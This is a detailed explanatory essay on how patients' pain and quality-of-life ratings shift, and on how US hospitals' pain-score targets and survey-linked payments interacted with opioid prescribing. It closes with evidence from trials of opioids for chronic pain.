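- Recalibration is a change in what the numbers mean to the patient. After a kidney stone, for example, the backache she used to call a 5 may become a 3.
- Reprioritization is a change in what matters most to her. After a car crash that permanently limits her movement, she may give more weight to her friendships and less to her physical abilities when she rates her quality of life.
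- Reconceptualization is a change in what she takes the question to be about. Someone who has been through depression may start to count exhaustion as part of her mental health, having previously thought of it as physical.

The same 1979 researchers proposed the then-test as a way to detect recalibration. At follow-up, patients rate how they are now and how they were before treatment. Both answers should reflect the same standard because the patient gives them at the same sitting. Researchers take the difference between the original "before" score and the recalled one as the size of the shift. For example, suppose a patient rated her knee at 60 out of 100 before surgery. At follow-up, she rates it at 80 and thinks it was only a 45 before surgery. Her gain is 20 points by the usual method and 35 by the then-test, so the shift is 15 points.

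This works only if she remembers her old knee accurately. The colonoscopy trial found that a few quiet minutes can change the memory of a procedure that ended the same day, and a then-test may ask about a state from a year or two ago. Sébille and colleagues list other influences. Patients may want to please the staff, or to feel that a hard recovery was worth the effort. They may also reconstruct the past by reasoning that surgery helps and their knee is fine now, so it must have been bad before. All of these would make the recalled score lower than the original one, even if the patient's standards had stayed the same.

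### Knee patients who remembered being worse

In *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, Marmura, Getgood and Bryant (2026) used the then-test with 171 people, average age 24, who were having surgery to rebuild a torn anterior cruciate ligament, which helps stabilize the knee. They completed two standard knee questionnaires before surgery, and again one and two years later. At each follow-up, they also filled in the questionnaires as they now thought they should have answered before surgery. The questionnaires produce six scores, each from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

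The averages for three of the scores after one year give an idea of the range:

| | Rated before surgery | Recalled a year later | Rated a year later | Gain from the original score | Gain from the recalled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms such as stiffness and swelling | 64.4 | 49.2 | 79.3 | 14.9 | 30.1 |
| Pain | 68.9 | 60.7 | 87.6 | 18.7 | 26.9 |
| Sport | 40.7 | 38.5 | 74.7 | 34.0 | 36.2 |

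Patients generally remembered their knees as worse than they had rated them before surgery. The average shift ranged from 3 to 18 points, depending on the score and the year, and only the one-year sport score showed no significant shift. Patients therefore thought surgery had helped them more than the usual before-and-after comparison suggests. For symptoms, the gain is twice as large when measured from the recalled score. A surgeon whose bonus depended on improvement would have a strong reason to use recalled scores as the baseline.

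About three quarters of patients shifted by at least 10 points on at least one score. The team chose this threshold to screen out small memory errors, but it is too low to do that well. When planning the study, they assumed that a patient's score varies at random with a standard deviation of 10 points. If so, two scores from someone with a perfect memory and unchanged standards would differ by at least 10 points almost half the time.

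The direction of the shifts is better evidence, because random variation should push as many ratings up as down. For symptoms after one year, 62% of patients recalled their knee as at least 10 points worse than they had originally rated it, and 13% recalled it as at least 10 points better. For sport the figures were 32% and 27%, which looks much more like random variation.

A change in the patients' standards may not explain the shift in symptom ratings. If people remember the worst of an experience best, as the peak-end rule suggests, patients might have been recalling the first weeks after the injury rather than the day they filled in the form. Marmura and colleagues acknowledge that their figures mix changed standards with faulty memory, and that no established method can separate the two. They defend their interpretation with earlier interviews in which the team showed patients their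 original scores. The patients didn't treat those scores as the truth, and talked about how the injury and recovery had changed their point of view. That supports a change of standards, although people asked to explain a discrepancy will often find a reason for it.

Shifts as large as the one for symptoms are unusual. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues reviewed 150 studies in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (2023), and 130 of those studies had detected response shift in at least one test. But most studies ran many tests, and only 16% of the 4,868 tests detected any. Recalibration was typically 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, about the size of the average placebo effect on patients' reports in the Cochrane review.

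An effect of that size can distort one patient's progress, or a clinic's average improvement, but still leave a randomized trial's comparison sound. If two groups have different operations and their standards change by the same amount, the difference between their final scores still reflects the operations. For this reason, Marmura and colleagues recommend comparing groups' follow-up scores, adjusted for their starting scores, rather than relying on each patient's change in score. The comparison fails if one of the treatments changes people's standards, as a course in coping with pain might.

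### When a new standard is good for the patient

Patients with life-threatening illnesses sometimes report a stable or even improving quality of life. Not all of these reports are errors to correct. A woman who can no longer run, but now cares more about her children than about running, may really have a better life than she did in the month after her diagnosis. Her own priorities are the right ones to use when she rates her quality of life.

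People can also get used to things they needn't put up with. Vanier and colleagues connect response shift to what philosophers call adaptive preferences, in which people unconsciously adjust what they want to what they think they can have. Many of the knee patients had reason to adjust, since 77% had stopped taking part in a sport by the end of the first year. Suppose one of them rates her knee as satisfactory because she no longer expects to play football. That is fine if she has found something she prefers, but if her new ligament has failed and a second operation could repair it, her satisfaction may keep her from finding out. Marmura and colleagues warn that trials could miss failed operations in the same way, and advise investigators to count them separately.

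*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* (Kwon, Russell and colleagues, 2022) uses an imaginary case to teach doctors about the problem. Bill, who is 70, rates his pain at 8 before radiation therapy for lung cancer and at 5 afterwards. His doctor notices that he still mentions discomfort and asks him to look at the two numbers together. Bill decides that the 8 should have been a 6, and adds that the pain doesn't seem to be lessening. He accepts the doctor's offer to refer him to a pain specialist. His original scores alone would have suggested that he had improved by three points and needed no further help.

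Bill's acceptance suggests a practical test for whether a patient's new standard is masking a problem. It probably is if she would want treatment on learning that it was available. If she knows her options and still feels the same way, she has more likely adapted in a healthy way. In asthma, the test has to include danger as well as discomfort, because a patient can get used to narrowed airways that put her at risk.

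A score-optimizing system could encourage either kind of shift. Patients may judge their pain against what their doctor told them to expect, so a surgeon could get better ratings by predicting a terrible recovery. A clinic could introduce its patients to people who are worse off, or teach them to view their symptoms more positively. Some of this is good care, since an honest warning prepares people for a hard month and coping skills can make a lasting illness easier to live with. But the same methods raise scores just as well when the warning is exaggerated or the illness is treatable.

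No known method reliably shifts patients' standards on purpose. Marmura and colleagues expected patients' coping styles and recent life events to predict how far their standards moved, but neither predicted it strongly. A clinic would not need a theory, however. It could try several leaflets and keep whichever one preceded the best scores, without knowing whether the leaflet had eased patients' pain or lowered their expectations.

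Better questions would reduce the effect of shifting standards on ratings. Marmura and colleagues suggest asking whether a patient can walk for ten minutes without pain, which leaves less room for interpretation than asking how much pain she has during the walk. Researchers can also ask patients to rate the health of an invented person, using the same description each time. If a patient rates that person's health a 7 in January and a 5 in June, her way of rating has probably changed, provided the description is close enough to her own experience for her to judge it.

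## Pain scores as targets in American hospitals

From the late 1990s, the organizations that run and inspect American hospitals pressed staff to record pain ratings routinely and respond to them. In 2012 the federal government began to base part of its payments to hospitals on how well patients thought their pain had been controlled. In the asthma, colonoscopy and knee studies, by contrast, investigators collected ratings for research, and nobody's income depended on the answers.

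The campaign began because doctors had left many patients in avoidable pain. In 1990 Mitchell Max, then president of the American Pain Society, a professional association, wrote an editorial about how little had improved, according to the Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons (2019). To make pain harder to overlook, the society wanted it to become the fifth vital sign, alongside temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. Nurses routinely chart these four, and an abnormal reading prompts someone to act. ACP Hospitalist (2014) quotes the society's appeal: "We need to train doctors and nurses to treat pain as a vital sign." *U.S. Military veterans and the opioid overdose crisis* dates the slogan to 1995, while *Pain as the fifth vital sign* credits it to James Campbell, another president of the society, in 1996.

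A nurse can check a doubtful temperature reading with a second thermometer, but has no instrument to check a pain score. The campaign asked clinicians to accept the patient's score and act on it.

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, made pain a national priority in 1998. The following year it began requiring a pain rating from 0 to 10 at every clinical encounter. In 2001 the Joint Commission, a private body that inspects and accredits more than 22,000 American health care institutions, told them to set policies for assessing and treating pain, train their staff, and respect the patient's right to pain management. One of its standards read "Pain is assessed in all patients."

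In *The Joint Commission Pain Standards*, the commission's David Baker stresses that it did not require hospitals to use drugs, let alone opioids, or to treat patients until their pain scores reached zero. The standards mentioned the veterans' health system's description of pain as the "fifth vital sign" only as an example of what some institutions were doing, and the commission removed it in 2002 after people raised concerns. In 2009 the commission dropped the requirement to assess every patient for pain, except in behavioral health care.

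Hospitals had to show inspectors that they were complying, however, and recording a pain score in every chart was an easy way to do so. *Pain management is high priority for surveyors* describes an early inspection at a hospital where an employee had spent months preparing her colleagues. She estimated that the inspectors spent about 20% of their time looking for evidence that staff were managing pain, and they looked for it whenever they opened a chart. Baker acknowledges that some organizations may have continued to assess everyone after the rule changed.

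### How a rating became a dose

Some hospitals also used pain scores to choose the treatment. The University of South Alabama's *Pain Management Algorithm for Verbal Patients* (2019), for example, is a flowchart that staff follow. A patient who rates her pain from 1 to 3 gets comfort measures and non-opioid drugs. From 4 to 6, she gets acetaminophen, plus 10 mg of the opioid oxycodone every four hours as needed. At 7 or above, on an ordinary ward, she gets 4 mg of intravenous morphine every four hours as needed. Staff then check whether her pain is under control and step up the treatment if it isn't.

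Doctors compare opioids in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), which convert each dose to the equivalent dose of morphine. Ten milligrams of oxycodone is 15 MME. A patient who rates her pain 4 instead of 3 therefore goes from no opioid to as much as 90 MME a day, if she takes all six possible doses. One point is a small margin, because a patient who has just revised her idea of a 10 could easily change her score by more than that.

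After a cancer hospital adopted a numerical algorithm for treating pain, patients' average satisfaction rose from 4.13 to 4.38 out of 5 (Vila et al., 2005). Over the same period, the rate of opioid oversedation, in which the drug makes a patient dangerously drowsy and can slow her breathing, rose from 11.0 to 24.5 per 100,000 inpatient days. In a 200-bed hospital that was always full, the number of cases would rise from about 8 to about 18 a year.

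A hospital that tracked only satisfaction scores would have judged the algorithm a success. The scores did not reflect oversedation, the main danger of the treatment, because even at the higher rate it happened about once in every 4,000 inpatient days, far too rarely to lower an average rating. Patients may well have had good reason to be more satisfied, since opioids relieve pain after surgery and many probably had less pain.

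Staff had documented a drop in consciousness before the emergency in 94% of the oversedated patients, and acting on it could have prevented much of the harm. A very drowsy patient can still wake when a nurse speaks to her, rate her pain as 8 out of 10, and fall asleep again. If the next dose depends only on that score, she gets more of the drug that is making her drowsy. An experienced nurse might withhold the dose, but that would go against hospital policy and leave a high score untreated on the chart.

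The study compared one hospital at two different times, so other changes could have contributed to the rise. Staff who were paying more attention to pain treatment may also have reported its complications more reliably. Neither possibility would explain the 94% figure, which is based on what staff had already recorded about the patients who were harmed.

### Whether routine scoring reduced pain

The fifth vital sign policy was based on the prediction that staff who had to measure pain would treat it better. Researchers tested this at a veterans' medical center by comparing the records of 300 clinic visits before the 1999 requirement with 300 afterwards (summarized in American Medical News, 2006). Doctors examined the source of pain in 26% of patients in both periods. They prescribed a new painkiller to 9% of patients before the requirement and 11% after, changed an existing one for 7% and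 4%, and made a follow-up plan for 10% and 9%. None of the differences was statistically significant.

Many of the patients in those comparisons may have had little pain to treat. The results are more telling for the 79 patients whose charts recorded a pain score of 4 or higher after the requirement came in. Of these, 52% received no new treatment for pain at that visit, and 22% had records with no sign that a doctor had paid the pain any attention. Some may already have had a satisfactory treatment, or have come about something more urgent.

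*An enhanced pain assessment scale and feedback to hospital nurses can improve* describes a study of more than 3,900 patients in a large American hospital in 2002 and 2003. The investigators gave nurses a four-item pain scale and regular feedback on patients' scores, introducing these ward by ward to compare matched units. The rate at which nurses assessed pain rose to 85%, and doctors prescribed more suitable painkillers, but patients' pain did not fall.

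Results from emergency departments are more encouraging, though mixed. NEJM Clinician describes an Australian department that required triage nurses to record a pain score for every patient. The share of patients with a recorded score rose from 73% to 93%, and the median wait for a painkiller fell from 123 to 95 minutes. There was no control group, so a quieter season could have contributed to the shorter wait. In Malaysia, Rahman and Ananthanosamy (2014), in *The display effects of patients’ self-assessment on traumatic acute pain*, randomly assigned 216 injured patients to have their scores displayed to staff or not. Those with displayed scores were 6.5% more likely to receive a painkiller, but in a trial of that size the difference could be due to chance. Scores probably help most where the main risk is that staff forget someone is waiting in pain. They probably help less in clinics for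 chronic conditions, where the doctor usually knows about the pain but lacks a good treatment for it.

### Numbers that staff changed

Some recorded pain scores did not come from patients. *What's the score in pain assessment?* (von Baeyer, 2012) cites studies in which health workers altered patients' scores when recording them, or wrote down their own estimates instead. Von Baeyer attributes this partly to the charts, which typically have one box for pain at each time point. If a patient who is sweating and groaning reports a 2, the nurse has nowhere to record both the score and what she sees, so she may settle on a 5.

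The nurse's judgment could be sound. Von Baeyer describes a six-year-old who is rigid and groaning a few hours after major surgery but rates his pain at 0. He may misunderstand the scale, hope to go home, want to avoid worrying his parents, or fear that a higher number means another needle. Withholding a painkiller because of the 0 would be cruel. But if the nurse charts a 7 as his answer, anyone who later reads the record will mistake her estimate for the boy's own rating.

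Staff also recorded numbers that patients had not given. In outpatient clinics where staff recorded a numerical score for 98% of patients, about half the patients said staff had asked about their pain in words rather than on the 0 to 10 scale. Those patients' scores were more likely to understate their pain. A nurse who asks "Any pain today?", hears "not too bad" and types a 2 probably saves a minute while still meeting the requirement to record a score.

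A score can also improve this way without any change in the patient. The woman with the broken wrist could say 7 and staff could record a 4. Von Baeyer does not claim that staff lower scores to please managers, and the studies he cites concern ordinary care. But staff would be more tempted to record a lower score on a ward where every 7 requires a treatment, a second assessment and a note explaining the result.

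### The hospital survey and the money attached to it

Pain was linked to hospital payment through a patient survey, the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS), rather than through the pain ratings in patients' charts. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs federal health insurance for older Americans, launched the survey in 2006 and began publishing hospitals' results in 2008. Hospitals send it to a random sample of adult patients, regardless of insurer, between two days and six weeks after they go home.

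CMS's *The HCAHPS Survey, Pain Management, and Opioid Misuse* (2016) describes the original pain questions. Patients first reported whether they had needed medicine for pain, and 73% said they had. Those patients then rated how often their pain had been well controlled and how often staff had done everything they could to help with it, choosing never, sometimes, usually or always.

The payment formula counted only the percentage of patients who chose "always". A hospital got full credit for moving a patient from "usually" to "always" but none for moving one from "never" to "sometimes", however much that change meant to the patient. Hospitals could therefore raise their scores most easily among patients who were already fairly comfortable.

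The survey also excluded patients who died in the hospital, and relatives could not answer on a patient's behalf. A fatal opioid overdose on the ward would therefore not lower the hospital's pain score, and might raise it slightly if the patient's pain had been hard to control.

The payment itself was small. In fiscal 2016, a program that rewarded hospitals for quality affected 1.75% of their basic Medicare payments for inpatient care. Patients' experience made up 25% of the quality score, and pain was one of eight equally weighted parts of that experience. The share of payment that depended on pain was therefore:

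1/8 × 25% × 1.75% = about 0.055%

For a hospital with $100 million a year in these payments, that is about $55,000. CMS concluded that hospitals had no incentive to prescribe opioids. It added that non-drug treatments, clear explanations or realistic expectations could satisfy patients.

Clinicians who asked CMS questions at a webinar that January were unconvinced. An emergency physician with more than 40 years' experience accused the agency of ignoring its part in the opioid epidemic, and said doctors could not treat patients correctly under the threat of bad satisfaction scores. Another participant argued that the survey could encourage opioid prescribing without mentioning opioids, because doctors knew that patients wanted the drugs and that the scores would be public. CMS replied that patients expect pain control, not a particular drug, and that it had not designed the survey for emergency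 rooms or for judging individual doctors.

Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS officials to hospitals stop misusing HCAHPS measures* reports that three CMS officials complained that many hospitals had broken down their HCAHPS results and tied them to the pay of individual physicians or groups. CMS could discourage this but had no power to stop it. A sum that was trivial for a hospital could therefore become a noticeable part of one doctor's bonus, so CMS's calculation and the doctors' complaints may both have been accurate.

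Scores for individual doctors were also very unreliable. CMS recommended at least 300 completed surveys a year for a hospital. Suppose a doctor has 20, and that over the long run 70% of her patients would answer "always". By chance alone, her score in a given year could easily fall between 50% and 90%. By comparison, the national figure for well-controlled pain had risen only from 67% to 71% in more than seven years. If she prescribed more opioids after a bad year, her score would probably recover even if the pills had made no difference, and she might wrongly credit them for the improvement.

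### Whether more opioids earned better scores

Doctors feared that withholding opioids would lower their survey scores. Lee and colleagues (2017) tested this in 47 Michigan hospitals, as described in AJMC's *HCAHPS Pain Scores Not Associated With Opioid Prescribing After Surgery*. The study covered 31,481 patients who had surgery between 2012 and 2014, according to The Hospitalist. The team ranked the hospitals by the average amount of opioids that patients obtained in the 30 days after discharge. The lowest fifth prescribed less than 356 morphine milligram equivalents per patient, and the highest fifth more than 465. In the lowest fifth, 69.5% of patients reported that their pain was "always" well controlled, compared with 69.1% in the highest. The team still found no link after adjusting for differences between the patients.

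The study is limited because patients rated their pain in the hospital, while the team measured the pills they obtained after leaving. A surgeon could prescribe few take-home pills but still give plenty of morphine on the ward. The patients also all had the same private insurer.

Jena, Goldman and Karaca-Mandic (2016) found a small association between hospitals' pain-control ratings and opioid prescribing in a much larger group, covering 623,957 hospitalizations of Medicare patients at 2,512 hospitals. About 15% of stays led to a new opioid prescription within a week of discharge. Hospitals at the 75th percentile for pain control had a rate 0.89 percentage points higher than those at the 25th, a relative increase of 6%. This difference is small compared with the variation between hospitals, whose prescribing rates ranged from 10.5% at the 10th percentile to 20.0% at the 90th. The reason for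 the association is also unclear. Opioids may have improved some ratings, but hospitals that take pain seriously might both prescribe more readily and look after patients better in other ways.

A more direct test is to cut prescriptions and see whether the ratings change. OR Manager reports that 43 Michigan hospitals followed new guidelines and reduced the average opioid prescription after nine common operations from 26 pills to 18 within a year. Patients' ratings of pain and satisfaction did not change. Patients took only about half of the pills they received, even as prescriptions shrank, which would explain why the smaller prescriptions did not affect their ratings.

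A smaller study of keyhole hip surgery, *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy Do Not Change Patient*, had a similar result. The average prescription fell from 250 to 109 MME, while patients' ratings of pain control went from 4.78 to 4.76 out of 5. The second group had only 25 patients, so the study could have missed a modest fall in ratings, but a large one is unlikely.

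These results make it doubtful that surgeons needed to write large take-home prescriptions to protect their scores. Doctors' reports of pressure could still be accurate, because a doctor who believes that fewer pills will bring worse ratings may overprescribe even if she is wrong. The results also cover only pills taken home after surgery, so they provide little evidence about doses on the ward, where the oversedation in Vila's study occurred, or about patients who come to an emergency room asking for a particular drug.

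### From controlling pain to talking about it

In April 2016 Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing (PROP), a campaign group, asked CMS to remove the pain questions. PROP argued in its *Petition for Rulemaking* (2016) that the questions had encouraged aggressive opioid use in the hospital and on discharge. According to *HHS May Change HCAHPS for Pain Care*, the federal health department acknowledged that many clinicians felt pressure to use opioids this way, but repeated that little money was involved.

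That November, CMS (2016) removed pain scores from the payment formula, starting with fiscal 2018. It said there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect" on prescribing, but wanted to remove any financial pressure clinicians might feel. Jena and colleagues had published their association the same year, but a difference between hospitals cannot show that the payments caused it. Little money was at stake, so CMS would lose little by dropping the incentive even if the fear was mistaken.

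CMS then tested several replacement questions on patients from 51 hospitals. It chose to ask patients how often staff had talked with them about how much pain they had, and how often staff had talked with them about how to treat it. CMS's *Development of a New Communication About Pain Composite Measure* (2017) explains the choice.

| Patients discharged | What they rated | Part in payment |
|---|---|---|
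| 2006 to 2017 | How often staff controlled their pain well and did everything they could to help | Counted from 2012 until CMS dropped it for fiscal 2018 |
| January 2018 to September 2019 | How often staff talked about their pain and about treating it | None |
| Since October 2019 | Nothing about pain | None |

Under the new wording, the score measured whether staff talked to patients about their pain instead of whether they controlled it. Staff can always talk to a patient about her pain, but controlling it may be impossible or unsafe. A hospital could therefore improve its score by having a nurse mention pain on every round, without giving anyone a drug or any relief.

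With 300 surveys per hospital, the old question about pain control had a reliability of 0.71, meaning that about 71% of the variation between hospitals' scores came from real differences and the rest from chance. The new questions about communication reached 0.88 and 0.90, probably because hospitals differ more consistently in how their staff talk than in how much their patients hurt. Patients who reported more communication about their pain also tended to say that staff had controlled it better, but the correlations were only 0.39 and 0.42, so many patients must have had only the conversation or only the relief.

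CMS decided that even questions about whether staff had talked with patients about pain might still push them to prescribe opioids to raise scores. A presidential commission on the opioid crisis had recommended removing the pain questions. U.S. Congress' *HR 5775*, as the House of Representatives passed it, would have let CMS keep questions about pain if they took account of whether staff had explained the risks of opioids and the alternatives. CMS (2018) announced that it would remove the questions altogether, citing the SUPPORT Act, the opioid law enacted that year. CMS's *HCAHPS Update Training* (2019) told hospitals to use a survey of 29 questions instead of 32 for anyone discharged on or after October 1, 2019.

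Pain scores have not returned to the payment formula. CMS's *HCAHPS and Hospital VBP* (2024) lists the parts of the survey that will affect payment through fiscal 2030. They include communication, cleanliness, discharge information and the patient's overall rating of the hospital, but none is specifically about pain.

The overall rating preserves a weaker version of the old incentive. In the 2016 test, the two original pain questions predicted patients' overall rating better than any of the new ones. A hospital that leaves people in pain may still lose money through that rating, and a doctor who thinks opioids please patients still has a reason to prescribe them. But CMS can no longer tell from the survey which hospitals control pain badly. A later fall in prescribing would not prove that removing the questions had worked, because the number of opioid prescriptions had been declining since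 2013.

### How far pain targets caused the rise in prescribing

On the day PROP petitioned CMS, it also wrote to the Joint Commission and asked it to reexamine its pain standards for the same reason. Baker replied five days later (American Hospital Association, 2016). He argued mainly that opioid prescriptions had been rising for ten years before the 2001 standards and that the standards did not seem to speed up the growth. If the growth accelerated at all, he wrote, it did so around 1997 or 1998.

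The surgeon who made the same case in the Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons noted that American pharmacies dispensed 76 million opioid prescriptions in 1991 and 97 million in 1997, which is growth of about 4% a year. CMS similarly defended its survey by pointing out that patients first received it in 2006, long after prescribing and overdose deaths had begun to climb, and that it did not affect payment until 2012.

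Timing is strong evidence against the payment link as a major cause. Prescribing peaked in the early 2010s and was falling soon after the payments began, whereas a strong financial incentive should have pushed it up. The evidence is less favorable to the Joint Commission. CMS placed the steepest part of the rise in overdose deaths in the early 2000s, before its own survey but just as hospitals were putting the new pain standards into practice. This overlap doesn't show that the standards caused the rise, but it puts CMS's defense in some tension with the Joint Commission's.

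The prescription counts also don't capture dose or quantity. Ten low-dose pills and a hundred high-dose pills each count as one prescription, so doctors could have been giving much more of the drug without changing the trend. CMS's own presentation described a dramatic rise between 1980 and 2013 in the milligrams of oxycodone dispensed per person. Even an unchanged trend would not rule out an effect of the standards, since growth might have slowed after 2001 without them.

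Baker dated a possible acceleration to 1997 or 1998, before the 2001 standards but after the American Pain Society had launched its slogan, which it did by 1996. The timing is therefore stronger evidence against blaming the standards than against blaming the campaign behind them. Baker thought the increase probably began with concern about undertreated pain, and with pain specialists' efforts to calm doctors' fears about using opioids for people without cancer. The standards came out of that same movement. They seem to have given official backing to a change already under way, and apparently nobody has measured how much that backing added.

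Most accounts place more of the blame on opioid manufacturers. CMS told its webinar audience that sales representatives had misled doctors about the risk of addiction, that many doctors had come to believe opioids were safe and effective for chronic pain, and that this false marketing was clearly linked to the epidemic. CMS had a motive to blame others because its own survey was under attack, but *U.S. Military veterans and the opioid overdose crisis* reaches a similar conclusion from research, journalism and court cases. It adds that the companies used the "fifth vital sign" to justify aggressive marketing and deliberately sought out veterans in pain as customers.

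Marketing and pain scores are therefore hard to separate as causes. If a doctor had to respond to a pain score of 7 and a sales representative had told her that opioids were rarely addictive, opioids would have seemed a safe choice. If she had known the true risk, she might instead have chosen a different drug, physiotherapy or a frank talk about what treatment could achieve.

The Bulletin's column compares blaming the pain standards for the epidemic to blaming the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The comparison helps the Joint Commission less than it seems to. Heavy antibiotic use does breed resistance, and hospitals accept some resistance because untreated sepsis kills, but they also track it and restrict the drugs that drive it. The early pain standards put far more emphasis on finding and treating pain than on counting the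 harm that treatment could do.

The Joint Commission has since changed that emphasis. *Cancer pain assessment and management* reports that, under the commission's standards that took effect in 2018, numerical scales alone are inadequate for monitoring pain, and staff should also assess how pain affects what patients can do and whether they are progressing towards their treatment goals.

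## Opioids for chronic pain, and the dose limits that followed

Most of the Michigan surgery patients needed opioids only briefly, but people with chronic pain, which typically lasts more than three months, may take them for years. Over that time, a dose that improves the next pain score can leave the patient no better off. Doctors who kept raising doses for these patients were often following the principle of "titrate to effect", which means increasing the dose step by step until the patient reports enough relief.

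The principle comes from the care of the dying. The anesthesiologist Jane Ballantyne and the psychiatrist Mark Sullivan, both at the University of Washington, give its history in *When pain is chronic, is a pain score the right basis*, an article for the International Association for the Study of Pain. In the 1980s many people with cancer died in severe pain because drug regulations, short supplies and stigma kept doctors from giving them opioids. The World Health Organization responded in 1985 with a stepladder of treatments, in which doctors were to start with mild painkillers, move up to opioids, and increase the dose according to the pain the patient reported. Ballantyne and Sullivan regard this as the first time doctors thought of treating a measured score instead of a description of suffering.

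Adjusting opioid doses to pain scores suited dying patients well. Pain from a growing tumor tends to worsen with the disease, so a higher score usually means there is more pain to relieve, and opioids usually relieve this kind of pain in proportion to the dose. Someone with weeks to live also has little time to develop long-term problems from the drugs, so giving too little is usually a worse mistake than giving too much.

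Chronic back pain is less predictable. Its intensity may be unrelated to anything on a scan, and the patient's mood and circumstances noticeably affect it. Ballantyne and Sullivan add that only opioids lower a pain score fast enough to satisfy the principle. A doctor who judges treatments by next week's score will conclude that an exercise program that takes months to help has failed, and will choose opioids even if exercise would have left the patient better off by the end of the year.

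### How every dose can help while the year gets no better

As a patient develops tolerance to an opioid, the same dose relieves less pain. Dependence means the body has adapted to the drug, so missing a dose brings on withdrawal, which can be painful. The next pill relieves pain that earlier pills helped to cause, so a patient who reports that it works is telling the truth. Long-term use may also cause opioid-induced hyperalgesia, in which the drug makes a person more sensitive to pain.

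Tolerance and hyperalgesia look the same on a chart, because in both cases the pain score rises gradually on an unchanged dose. But a higher dose can overcome tolerance for a while, whereas it would make hyperalgesia worse.

The evidence for hyperalgesia in people is suggestive. *Impact of treatment duration on the effectiveness of opioid analgesia* (Froentjes, Barrington and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews. One, of 26 non-randomized studies, suggested that long-term opioid users have lower pain thresholds than other people. That could be because people who are sensitive to pain are more likely to end up taking opioids. The other covered 27 randomized trials, in which patients given a single dose of a potent opioid during surgery had more pain afterwards and used more opioids. Randomization rules out prior sensitivity as the explanation, but tolerance that develops within hours could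 produce the same result. Neither review shows how much hyperalgesia adds to the pain of someone who takes opioid tablets for a year.

These changes could mislead a doctor. For example, a hypothetical patient's back pain averages 6 out of 10 without opioids. Her doctor starts her on 20 MME a day and raises the dose every three months. Each time, her pain score falls two points immediately, then climbs steadily by two and a half.

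| | Daily dose | Score before the change | Score just after | Score three months later | Average for the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 20 MME | 6 | 4 | 6.5 | 5.25 |
| April to June | 40 MME | 6.5 | 4.5 | 7 | 5.75 |
| July to September | 60 MME | 7 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| October to December | 80 MME | 7.5 | 5.5 | 8 | 6.75 |

The doctor has seen four improvements of two points each, but the patient's average for the year is 6, the same as without the drug. A clinic that surveyed her only in the days after each change would record an average of 4.75. Her score at the end of the year is 8. If her doctor now cuts the dose, withdrawal may push it higher, which will look like proof that she needs the drug.

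Froentjes and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in 27 trials of opioids for chronic low back pain or osteoarthritis, nearly all against placebo. They counted the patients whose pain improved meaningfully, which usually meant by at least 30%. In trials of up to four weeks, patients on opioids were 42% more likely to improve this much than patients in the control group, or about one extra patient for every seven treated. In trials of 12 weeks or more, they were 9% less likely. The confidence interval for the longer trials ran from 27% less likely to 14% more likely, so the results are compatible with a small benefit, no benefit or some harm.

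Part of that decline may come from how the team counted dropouts. It treated everyone who left a trial as unimproved, and longer trials give patients more time to quit because of opioid side effects such as constipation and drowsiness. Average pain scores show a weaker trend, with the advantage of opioids shrinking from 6 points out of 100 in short trials to 3 in long ones, and that change could be due to chance. It is more certain that the benefit is small, since the results ruled out an average advantage of 8 points or more at any duration.

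*Effectiveness of Opioids for Low Back Pain*, a 2026 review, is more favorable, finding that opioids gave some relief in most of its placebo-controlled trials of 8 to 12 weeks. Trial design may explain some of the disagreement. Froentjes and colleagues had excluded ten trials in which everyone first took opioids for some weeks, and only those who did well were then randomly assigned to continue or switch to placebo. In such trials of 12 weeks or more, patients who stayed on opioids were 29% more likely to report meaningful relief. But withdrawal may have made the patients on placebo feel worse, and many could probably tell which group they were in.

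### The SPACE and OPAL trials

Before 2018, no randomized trial had followed opioid treatment for chronic pain over a full year. Krebs, Gravely and colleagues reported the first such trial, SPACE, in *Effect of Opioid vs Nonopioid Medications on Pain-Related Function* (2018). They recruited 240 patients from veterans' clinics around Minneapolis who had moderate to severe back, hip or knee pain despite taking painkillers. Half received opioids, starting with fast-acting morphine, oxycodone or hydrocodone. The other half started with acetaminophen or anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen and could move on to other medicines.

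In both groups a pharmacist changed drugs and doses to improve the patient's ratings and progress towards personal goals. The trial therefore compared two ways of titrating to effect, one with opioids and one mostly without them. The opioid dose could not exceed 100 MME a day.

The primary endpoint was how much pain interfered with patients' lives, and the main secondary one was how bad the pain was. Both scales run from 0 to 10, and higher scores are worse.

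| Average score | Start | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference, opioids | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Interference, other drugs | 5.5 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Pain, opioids | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Pain, other drugs | 5.4 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

Function was the same with and without opioids, and pain over the year was slightly but significantly lower without them. Krebs and colleagues had expected opioids to do better on both. The half-point gap in pain at 12 months was below the one point that the team considered important to patients. Patients on opioids also reported twice as many drug-related symptoms, an average of 1.8 against 0.9 from a list of 19, though their anxiety scores were slightly better.

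Patients knew which drugs they were taking, which probably favored opioids even though they did worse. In most trials, this knowledge would be a serious weakness. Before the trial, patients rated the effectiveness of opioids for long-term pain at 7.8 out of 10 and the other drugs at under 6. Patients assigned to the other drugs were also more likely to have hoped for opioids (37% against 21%), so disappointment should have made their ratings worse.

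Unlike the invented patient's pain, the opioid group's pain fell within three months and stayed down. Most took low or moderate doses, and in any three-month period fewer than 15% averaged 50 MME a day or more, so the trial can't show what happens when a doctor keeps raising the dose. A doctor who sees a patient's pain fall from 5.4 to 4.0 and stay there might be convinced that opioids work, unless the doctor can also see that similar patients did at least as well on other drugs. The trial had no placebo group, so nobody can tell how much either group would have improved anyway.

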